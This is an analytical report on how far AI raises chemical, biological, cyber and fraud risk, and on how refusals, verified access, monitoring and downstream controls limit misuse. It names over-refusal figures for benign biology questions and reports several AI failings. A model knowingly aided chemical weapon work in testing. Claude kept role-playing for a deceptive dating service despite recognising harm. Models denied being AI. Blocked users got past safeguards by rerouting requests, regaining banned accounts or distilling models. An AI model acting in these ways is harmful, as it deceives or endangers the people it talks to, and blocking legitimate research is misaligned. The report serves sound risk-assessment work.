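| Ten times as many people can get the ingredients | 12 |

With these numbers, perfect advice on production would slightly more than triple the number of attacks. That is a serious increase, but weaker controls could do much more damage because so few people get past them now. Aum could buy what it wanted, so the first stage was easy for it and the later ones mattered more.

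### Could AI weaken the controls?

Jogalekar worries most that AI will make controls on ingredients less effective. The controls depend on fixed lists of chemicals, which governments change slowly and by consensus. The treaty's lists did not include Novichok, a type of nerve agent, until 27 months after its first use. He argues that AI tools could help people find gaps in the lists, which would let knowledge partly make up for a lack of materials. He expects this to make attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable", and thinks that even a few more successful attacks could seriously disrupt a country.

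He describes what the tools could make possible, but gives no example of an attacker who has used them this way. An attacker who departs from known weapons also loses some of the advantage Danzig described, because there may be no reliable recipe to follow. Avoiding the shortage of materials could therefore create a shortage of knowledge. AI would have to help with both problems, and a trained chemist could probably use that help better than a novice.

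In a widely cited 2022 study, researchers used drug-discovery software to generate tens of thousands of molecules that the software predicted would be highly toxic. But proposing molecules is much easier than making them, and the toxicity predictions may be wrong. Aum's difficulties came after it had chosen a weapon, so a longer list of candidates would not have solved them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a working group of 15 experts to study AI during 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts warn that people could misuse AI to design or modify toxic chemicals with less expertise and in less time, which would ease shortages of both knowledge and labor. But design is only the first part of the work, and the experts do not estimate how much easier an attack would become.

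They also consider what would happen if people combined AI design tools with automated laboratories that accept remote orders. The customer might never have to buy or handle the ingredients. The laboratory would buy them instead, and it might have a legitimate reason to do so, so monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would give the authorities "only a partial picture". Preventing an attack would depend more on whether the laboratory checked its customers and understood what they had ordered.

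This is mostly a future concern. The working group says that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and cites a count of 15 organizations offering remote access to them. It recommends that the OPCW monitor the field, keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and develop warning signs of misuse for national authorities. It also suggests that companies verify their users and screen for attempts to design prohibited chemicals. OPCW inspectors could also benefit from AI, for example to find inconsistencies in what governments declare about their chemical industries.

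### What has anyone measured?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published chemical equivalent of Active Site's trial, which tested whether AI helps people do biological laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones in tests of AI models. Part of the difficulty is legal, because researchers who study AI's help with weapons, or publish their findings, could inadvertently break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

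The closest published evidence comes from researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, who studied written attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Those planning chemical attacks had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in the field.

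One group planned with AI from the start, and another used only the internet. A third group planned with the internet and then revised its plan with AI. This let the researchers separate AI's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They scored each stage separately, from getting materials to carrying out the attack, so the method could in principle show where AI helps most.

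Gupta and colleagues confirmed that AI materially improved plans only for radiological weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion. In all four fields, some of the AI's instructions were as good as an expert's by at least one measure, but good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans. This result is some evidence against a large effect on chemical planning by people with little training, but not against a smaller one. The study also could not test whether anyone would have obtained the materials or done the work.

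Most other public results come from developers' reports on their own models, and many of these test only knowledge. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a test with 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry, alongside 1,273 on biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an uplift trial for biological weapons but relies on a multiple-choice test for chemical weapons. It acknowledges that a higher score does not by itself show that a model can help someone make or use them.

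Anthropic's two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview were both in biology, and its published assessment covered chemical evaluations in about a page. For each model, Anthropic draws one conclusion that covers chemical and biological weapons together. It judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon in this combined category. It judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability, though it was uncertain. Neither conclusion shows how much the model would help with a chemical weapon in particular.

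SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 "knowingly supported" efforts toward a chemical weapon during tests before its release. This is evidence that the model failed to refuse, but it doesn't show that the help was useful or that the person could not have found it elsewhere. Anthropic still rated the overall risk of catastrophe from the model as very low.

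Grouping chemistry with biology would matter less if AI affected both equally. The newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap*, by osint4cbrne, says that OpenAI also treats them as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. It warns that chemical risk could rise unnoticed if the two risks diverge. Danzig's account suggests why they might. If chemists can work from a recipe, written advice could be more useful in chemistry than in biology, where novices also have to learn to handle living material. But if the recipe was never what attackers lacked, better advice may change little until they have the ingredients.

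A laboratory trial could test part of this by asking chemistry students and novices to make a harmless compound, with and without AI. If the students did well without AI, only the novices could gain much from it. But the researchers would have to supply the ingredients, so the trial would not test the difficulty of obtaining them, which Jogalekar considers the most important obstacle.

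## What do experts expect if one barrier falls?

Unlike trials, forecasts can cover every stage of an attack at once. In a conditional forecast, experts estimate a risk, then estimate it again assuming one barrier has weakened, for example because novices have become better at laboratory work. If the second estimate is much higher, the experts think that barrier is holding attackers back, but if it is nearly the same, they must think something else would still stop most attacks.

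### A test that AI had already passed

The most direct examples come from biology. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised it under 13 suppositions about what AI could do. The median expert estimate was 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

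The median respondent in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts therefore put the current risk at 1.5%, though the experts did not realize this.

The fivefold rise doesn't isolate the effect of better troubleshooting advice. An AI model that can match top virologists is probably also better at planning, programming and finding information, so the experts were imagining several barriers falling together. They also gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, when they supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That is odd, because the test score is meant to warn of that ability. The experts may have thought that a model matching top virologists would help trained scientists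 too, or the medians may be too imprecise for the difference to be meaningful.

### Predicting what novices could do

The institute's next study tested forecasts against the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. They made their predictions before Active Site reported the results.

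| Median prediction | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions of success rates, but they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. Their main mistake was overestimating novices. Like the weapons veterans Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they may have forgotten how much they once had to learn. If 30% of novices could have succeeded with the internet alone, bench skill would have been a much weaker barrier than it was. With only 17 virologists, however, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

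Righetti argues in his article for METR (2026) that recording predictions in advance gives readers a useful reference point. Without them, people on either side could have said they expected the result all along.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They cut their forecasts of how many novices could produce a complete virus by much more, which suggests they thought novices' bench skill accounted for only part of the danger.

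This panel's starting median was 0.3%, no higher than the earlier panel's baseline, even though o3 had already passed the test that the earlier panel associated with a risk of 1.5%. The panels contained different people, but the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the figure. People may revise their estimates much less when a hypothetical comes true than they said they would.

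### How much extra risk comes from extra skill?

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill produced about 2.3 times the risk. An elasticity expresses the relationship in one number:

elasticity = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.53

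An elasticity of 1 would mean that risk rises in proportion to skill, and 0 would mean that skill makes no difference. At about 0.5, skill has to quadruple for risk to double. The 0.5 figure is calculated from two published medians, and the forecasters did not give it themselves. Rounding alone could put the true value anywhere from 0.38 to 0.68.

The other barriers forecasters presumably have in mind, such as obtaining materials or avoiding the police, don't by themselves lower the elasticity. In the multiplicative model, a fivefold gain at one stage still makes success five times as likely, whatever the other stages are. The elasticity might be lower because newly skilled people are less likely than already skilled people to attempt an attack or to get through its other stages, or because much of the risk is unrelated to novices.

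The second explanation fits the survey well. The survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks and did not limit attackers to novices. If accidents, states and trained scientists accounted for 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3%, novices would account for the other 0.1. Making novices five times as capable would then raise the total only to 0.7%, the median answer, even if the risk from novices rose fivefold too.

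A third answer provides a rough check. When forecasters supposed that half of the participants succeeded, ten times as many as before, they gave a median of 1.3%. The invented split predicts 1.2%, while a constant elasticity of 0.53 predicts 1.0%. Forecasters could therefore believe both that bench skill is the binding constraint for novices and that novices pose a minority of today's risk.

Righetti modeled a lone attacker and left out accidents and states, so the elasticity in his model should be closer to 1. He supposed that AI had taught another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and could also help plan an attack. Six subject-matter experts reviewed his model and gave their own estimates.

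| Forecast | Rise in capability | Rise in risk | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, 25% of novices succeed | 5-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.53 |
| Parry and colleagues, 50% of novices succeed | 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 0.64 |
| Righetti, own estimate | 11-fold | 7-fold | 0.81 |
| Righetti, median of six experts | 4.7-fold | 3-fold | 0.71 |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows use novices' success in a trial, while the last two count everyone capable of making a virus. The reviewers had also read Righetti's estimates before giving their own.

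Intent helps explain why his elasticity is still below 1. Most of the newly capable people in his scenario have no doctorate in biology, and he assumes they are much less likely to attempt an attack than people with one. He also assumes that some would become more willing once AI had improved their chances, so he doubles the rate at which science graduates would try. Without that assumption, risk would have risen less.

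Righetti's starting estimate was about 2,000 expected deaths a year. When he raised only science graduates' success rate in the laboratory, from about 1% to 10%, the estimate stayed below 10,000. When he also raised the share who would attempt an attack to one in a million, it exceeded 100,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether easier laboratory work attracts more attackers.

These forecasts measure the effect of knowledge and skill much better than the effect of labor. To compare the two directly, researchers could ask the same forecasters what would happen if novices became five times as likely to succeed, and what would happen if each attempt took trained people a fifth of the time.

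### Which part of a cyberattack would AI change?

Cyber risk models come closer to that comparison. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) calls AI-enabled hacking one of the most developed areas of AI risk modeling, partly because researchers can use established tests of hacking ability.

For each of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without useful AI. They chose the necessary steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog that divides attackers' behavior into 14 kinds of activity, such as entering a network or moving through it. They estimated the chance of completing each step, assuming the previous one had succeeded. They then multiplied these chances to get the success rate, one of the model's four factors alongside the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage.

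Experts then read about a hacking task and assumed that AI could complete it and every easier task on the same test. They re-estimated each factor under that assumption, then repeated this for harder tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the aim is to estimate the risk from a model of any given capability. The experts' estimates form a series of conditional forecasts showing which factors would change as AI improved.

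For a single scenario, ransomware against a small company, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds.

In the models, AI from late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that attackers would still lack infrastructure and would be more likely to be detected if they attacked more often.

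This seems to suggest that labor is not the binding constraint, since saved hours should let each attacker make more attempts. But the simulated experts may have been least reliable on this point. In the ransomware scenario, their estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% too low, multiplying them would give a result that was too low by a factor of about 37. The human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger.

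The humans may be the ones who were wrong, because nobody knows the true figures. They disagreed far more about quantities than about success rates, and one gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing that it was lower. Saved labor could also be counted under a different factor. If an attack comes to require little enough work to be worth someone's time, the model counts that person as an additional attacker, even though they already knew how to do it.

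In some scenarios, the simulated experts thought that lack of knowledge limited attackers. For attacks on large infrastructure, they repeatedly said that existing AI could not help much with sophisticated intrusions, but they expected a much greater effect once it could. For state espionage, they thought AI might even hinder attackers, and the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the simulated experts narrowing the range of possible outcomes. The Chinese and Russian operations that Anthropic uncovered also make it hard to believe that AI mainly hinders spies.

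### Why fraud and chemistry lack similar forecasts

There seem to be no comparable forecasts for romance scams or chemical attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that neither chemical weapons nor harmful manipulation has a shared catalog of attack steps like the one for cyber. Each team must therefore devise its own list, which makes results harder to compare.

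In the cyber scenario closest to fraud, an amateur uses deceptive emails to steal money or data. This scenario had the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts said AI could save labor by writing personalized messages and gathering information about victims. But they based their forecasts on tests of hacking, which are a poor guide to whether an AI model can win someone's trust. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a suitable test of deception.

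Forecasts tend to include chemical weapons in broader categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The figure doesn't show whether the experts were worried about chemical weapons, or which barrier they expected to fall.

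Better questions would reflect how these crimes work. Chemical experts could estimate how many attacks would occur if everyone had perfect instructions but ingredients were still controlled, and how many would occur if the controls failed but the instructions were no better. Fraud investigators could compare a world in which conversation took scammers no effort with one in which every scammer was as persuasive as the best specialist.

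### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. An annual risk of 0.3% implies about a 1.5% chance over five years, and 1.5% a year implies about 7%. Saeri and colleagues' figure is higher, but it covers many more kinds of event. It is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise more than they would the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

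The forecasters behind those medians disagreed widely. In the survey about the Active Site trial, the middle half of the initial risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. The change in risk a forecaster expects may be more reliable than their estimate of its level, because someone who is always pessimistic will give high figures both before and after the supposition. To measure that change, it would be better to calculate each forecaster's elasticity and report the median, since a ratio of group medians may not match anyone's view.

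Forecasters' estimates converged after they saw the trial result and one another's answers. They may have learned from the evidence or simply moved toward the group, and the survey can't show which.

The risk estimates themselves are almost impossible to check. If the annual chance of a major outbreak is 0.3%, the chance of seeing at least one reaches 50% only after about 230 years. At 1.5%, that would take about 46 years. Researchers can check only intermediate predictions, such as when AI will pass a test or how many novices will finish a task.

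Forecasters have a mixed record on such questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters". Expecting little from AI would have helped someone predict the Active Site result but hurt them in the tournament, so the superforecasters' success with the trial is a weak reason to prefer their forecasts in general.

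The known errors could also make a risk forecast either too low or too high. AI passed the virology test years earlier than experts expected, but models of about the same generation helped novices in the laboratory less than forecasters expected.

After seeing the trial result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These estimates may be too low, since newer models already give better advice on problems from the trial. A repeat could test the prediction, but it would not show whether forecasters are right about how much risk the extra skill would add.

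Adding detail to the models won't necessarily make them more accurate. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten factors has 45. Most models ignore these links, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Adding steps can therefore make a model look more precise than it is. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect models and checking whether they rank possible defenses in the same order, even if they disagree about the amount of harm.

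## Where do model refusals prevent harm?

A model can refuse to explain something or to do work for an attacker. Either refusal prevents harm only if the attacker needs what is withheld and can't easily get it elsewhere. Refusing to do the work helps only if the model can also tell the harmful request from ordinary ones.

The harm that refusals prevent depends as much on attackers' alternatives as on the refusal rate. Suppose a company's best model would make 40 attacks succeed that would otherwise fail. If it refuses 95% of the attackers and they have no alternative, it prevents 38 of those attacks. But if those attackers can use another model that helps them three-quarters as much, 28 or 29 of the 38 attacks succeed anyway, and the refusals prevent only nine or ten.

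### Applying the tests to each domain

Refusing to explain makes the most sense in biology. The novices in Active Site's trial had the internet, but some still seem to have lacked correct information, so good advice would have been useful and scarce. The models in that trial had no classifiers and still made little measurable difference, which suggests refusals would have prevented little harm by novices in mid-2025. Refusals matter more now that models make fewer mistakes. Refusing to provide labor is harder, because the planning, writing and data analysis that trained people want from AI look like ordinary science.

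In chemistry, an explanation of how to make a weapon is little help to someone who can't get the ingredients, and a trained chemist may not need it. Help with buying materials could be more useful to an attacker, but a model may not recognize what the materials are for. Anthropic found a Russian buyer using Claude to procure goods with both military and civilian uses, and says such activity is particularly hard to prevent because each request for a price or a document seems mundane. An inquiry to a chemical supplier could look just as ordinary, though the goods in this case were not ingredients for chemical weapons.

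Refusing to explain hacking has limited value, since much of the material is public and chatbots did not get RAND's novices through the harder challenges. Refusing to do the hacking matters more, because an agent solved those challenges and a novice would struggle to find equally skilled labor elsewhere. But such refusals also hinder security professionals, who need the same work done on systems they have permission to test.

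Refusals do little to stop fraud by scam compounds. The compounds already have scripts, so a refusal to explain deception takes little away from them. If a model refuses to write to victims, they can have trafficked workers do it instead. A model also can't easily distinguish a scammer's friendly message from anyone else's. Refusals would do more to stop a newcomer who has no workforce.

### What happened when models refused

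In RAND's hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that half of the participants with AI met refusals. Of those, 40%, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups, and the extra exchanges made them less efficient.

Delay alone reduces the harm from an attacker who makes many attempts. If refusals added four hours to a 40-hour attempt, someone with 2,000 hours a year could make 45 attempts instead of 50. Someone planning a single attack would finish half a working day later. RAND thinks AI may help novices partly by motivating them to continue, so refusals could have a larger effect on novices if they led some to give up.

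The biology novices studied by Zhang and colleagues seem to have had even less trouble with safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6% of those with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The results section reports only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, and others may never have asked for anything a model would refuse. The figure is still some evidence that safeguards on the models of early 2025 seldom hindered users.

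Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but wrong answers could discourage determined users better than refusals, which prompt people to look elsewhere. Their experiment did not compare the two. Deliberately wrong answers could also waste a legitimate scientist's time or cause an accident, and users who learned that a model gave them would have reason to distrust all its other answers.

Companies have since added stricter safeguards, and Anthropic's five biology cases give some idea of their effect. In one, classifiers restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic thinks this substantially limited the help the models provided. In another, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The platform relaying the requests then began sending sensitive ones to a competitor's more permissive model,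 and the research continued. How much harm the block prevented therefore depends on how good the competitor's model was.

The classifiers let through most of the work in the two toxin cases because Anthropic built them to keep novices from developing known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. They were not meant to stop research on new compounds, which might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and so can't allow all the beneficial research while blocking all the harmful research.

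None of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of a company illicitly copying a model's abilities. These models have stronger safeguards than Anthropic's others, which may have kept attackers away. But they were available for only part of the period the report covers, Anthropic restricted access to some of them, and it may have missed some misuse.

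Safeguards work best when a request is openly malicious. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian operator developing malware, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent on the rest of the project.

Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting scam conversations through three widely used filters, Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, and the filters flagged 0.0% of them. Filters generally look for explicit harms such as hate speech or severe harassment, but these conversations looked like friendly talk. A filter strict enough to catch them might also block people seeking companionship or emotional support. The researchers also found that models from all the major vendors would pose as human and deny being AI.

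Claude did not always refuse when it recognized harm. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that the business was deceiving its users. But in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to people who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and still replied in character.

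### Blocking a narrow set of dangerous topics

One response is to refuse the most dangerous requests very strictly and leave almost everything else open. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for biology. Models would refuse all requests from general users on a small set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. They would give verified scientists access to a second set, which covers risky but legitimate research. Everyone would have access to the rest of biology, including general information about dangerous subjects.

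Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on a benchmark of 542 questions written by fifteen specialists with PhDs. It has 398 risky questions that models should refuse for general users and 144 benign ones that they should answer. Refusal rates on the risky questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, while most models answered more than 98% of the benign ones. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the benign questions.

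Newer models differ just as much. The figures below come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Model | Risky questions refused | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% |
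| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |

The main objection to refusals is that they also block legitimate users. Even after the improvement in November, Opus 5.5 refused more than 40% of the benign questions. The test overstates the burden on most biologists, because many of its benign questions are deliberately close to the boundary with dangerous ones. But people who develop vaccines or study outbreaks often work near that boundary.

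Refusing more risky questions doesn't always mean refusing many more benign ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change in how many benign ones it answered. Opus 5.5 became much more useful within a week without answering noticeably more risky questions. In both cases, the developer seems to have changed the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. Safeguards can also weaken after release. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the risky questions in early October and about 80% a month later.

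A high overall refusal rate can also hide poor targeting. Beam refused 62.9% of the questions about catastrophic harm but 67.3% of those about legitimate dual-use research. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a narrow policy should produce a much higher refusal rate on the catastrophic-harm questions than on the research ones. Marshall and colleagues found one dangerous topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question. Even among the four strictest models, that topic accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes on the risky questions.

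These tests measure whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone cause harm. Marshall and colleagues also used single questions, so the results don't show how models behave in a long conversation with someone determined to get an answer.

### When another model will answer

Strict refusals can also send people to other models. The most permissive model in Marshall and colleagues' study answered 379 of the 398 risky questions. Consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. Anyone willing to use the most permissive model would therefore get answers to nearly all the questions the strictest models refuse.

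Other models' answers may be much worse, however. Even leading models gave Active Site's novices some bad advice, and a weaker model could make more mistakes. A leading model's refusal can therefore prevent harm even when other models answer the same question, if its help would have been much better than the best permissive model's.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, make this difference hard to preserve. The strictest one in the study refused 47.1% of the risky questions. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't ban them, see what they ask or add a classifier to their copies. Marshall and colleagues say that open-weight models still trail the leading closed models but are steadily becoming more capable.

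Some companies may be closing the gap by training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, a process known as distillation. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorized distillation by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. Its research found that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even if few of the copied answers concern those subjects, but does not transfer the original model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but the security problem would exist regardless.

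If a permissive model catches up a year later, a refusal has delayed the attacker by a year. That delay could be valuable if governments and companies use it to strengthen other defenses, but it matters less against an attacker who is willing to wait.

### Checking who is asking

Verified access lets professionals use abilities that a company withholds from everyone else. It changes the second test for refusing labor, because the company no longer has to judge a request by its wording alone.

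OpenAI started such a program for security work in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders meet fewer refusals when they look for flaws, analyze malware or check patches. A smaller group gets a more permissive model for authorized penetration tests, subject to stronger verification and account controls.

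OpenAI's program still blocks password theft, attacks on other people's systems and other malicious activity for users at the broader verified level. OpenAI also requires people with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, since an attacker who stole an account would get the same access. Anthropic has a similar program for security work that could help either attackers or defenders.

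Biology companies and laboratories have similar arrangements. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a specialized biology model, through a trusted access program whose early partners included Amgen and Moderna. Anthropic concludes in its report that such programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

Verification burdens people who have done nothing wrong. They may have to wait for approval, and an independent researcher may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than an employee of a large company. Some will use a less restricted model instead. People Teran interviewed said that safeguards already often restrict beneficial work.

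Checking identity also doesn't reveal intent. The suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters worked at a US biodefense laboratory and would probably have passed an institutional check. A state weapons program could vouch for its own scientists. Verification should work better against outsiders, who have no credible institution to vouch for them, than against the trained insiders who could do the most with a model's help.

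Access controls can fail, too. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted security partners, but Teran notes reports of unauthorized access within days of the announcement. A small breach may still be better than general release, since a company can close a few accounts but can't easily take an ability back from the public.

Verified access does little to prevent romance scams, because friendly conversation doesn't require professional credentials. AI companies could check the businesses that buy their models in bulk, but a dating service may look legitimate until someone discovers that most of its profiles are fake.

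### Watching accounts over time

A request for labor, such as writing one message to a lonely stranger, can look innocent by itself. Account monitoring addresses this problem by revealing patterns across requests, such as thousands of personas that claim to be human.

An invented example shows why it helps to look at patterns of requests. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other people to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about one in 5,000. If each request were independent evidence of the same strength, ten would raise the chance to about 9% and fifteen to about 77%. If a company banned accounts at 77%, nearly a quarter of those it banned would be innocent. Real requests are also not independent, because a legitimate researcher working on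 a sensitive project will make many similar ones.

Companies therefore need to know which patterns of use indicate a dangerous user. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the number of attack techniques a user sought and the user's risk score (r = 0.27). Chat users and coding agent users had similar scores. The most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they linked the steps of an operation. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such sequences, including attacks in which an agent carries out many steps and chooses the next one itself.

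It combines this with real-time safeguards on its most capable models, which now block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It can then use monitoring to look for operations whose separate requests wouldn't be blocked.

The obvious objection is privacy, because a company can't recognize a pattern without keeping records of what people did. Anthropic says that identifying misuse requires at least basic data retention. Hospitals, law firms and businesses may have good reasons to want an AI provider to keep nothing. Such records can contain personal and company information. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people whose conversations other AI companies had sent to Claude, probably without telling them.

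Anthropic also says that scientists' accidental disclosures can give defenders valuable information about sensitive research. The scientists might call collecting this information surveillance. A company could intrude less by deleting most records quickly and letting staff read conversations only after an automated warning, but it would then miss some slow-moving operations.

Monitoring also tends to catch misuse after some harm has occurred. The dating-app personas talked to at least 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic studied. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform serving virus researchers, its operator regained access within days. A ban can still interrupt an operation and produce evidence for other companies or the police, but it doesn't affect someone running an open-weight model at home.

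### Defenses outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a malicious link. They therefore think defenses against misuse belong mainly downstream, such as in email scanners.

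The argument fits fraud well, and it applies to much of the labor that hackers and scientists want from AI. It is less convincing for an agent that carries out a whole attack. An agent that breaks into a network, copies the customer records and writes a ransom demand has far more evidence of harm than a chatbot that writes one email. The argument also doesn't rule out refusing a few explanations that have obvious dangers and few legitimate users.

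Downstream controls have a major advantage over refusals, because they can work whichever model the attacker used, or if he used none.

| Domain | Control | What it denies the attacker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Made-to-order DNA | Voluntary in the United States as of spring 2026 |
| Chemistry | Controls on ingredients | Materials | Depends on lists that governments change slowly |
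| Cyber intrusion | Repair of known software flaws | A way into the network | Often takes weeks |
| Fraud | Checks on payments | The proceeds | Victims often approve the payments themselves |

Payment checks come late in a scam, so blocking a payment can waste weeks of the scammer's work. If AI lets scammers hold conversations with almost no labor, blocking the payment wastes less of their work but still protects the victim's money.

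In computer security, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that organizations keep repairing known flaws and prepare for AI to make attackers more persistent. Repairs remove easy targets for attackers who rely on volume and force skilled attackers to find another way in. AI can also supply defenders with labor, which is one reason refusing all security work could be harmful.

Delay is the main weakness of these defenses. A company can change a classifier within days, but in Verizon's data, organizations typically take weeks to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Laws take longer. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require US suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify their customers. Teran reports that analysts doubt the bill's method of comparing orders with known sequences will be enough as AI design tools improve,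 and that they recommend exploring screening based on what a sequence does.

Teran also notes that biological vulnerabilities are far harder to patch than software vulnerabilities. A software company can send a fix to every customer, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Preventing the first successful attack therefore matters more in biology, which strengthens the case for accepting some unnecessary refusals there.

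The right defense also depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that sets out nine layers of defense. It concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state program, which other countries have to deter.

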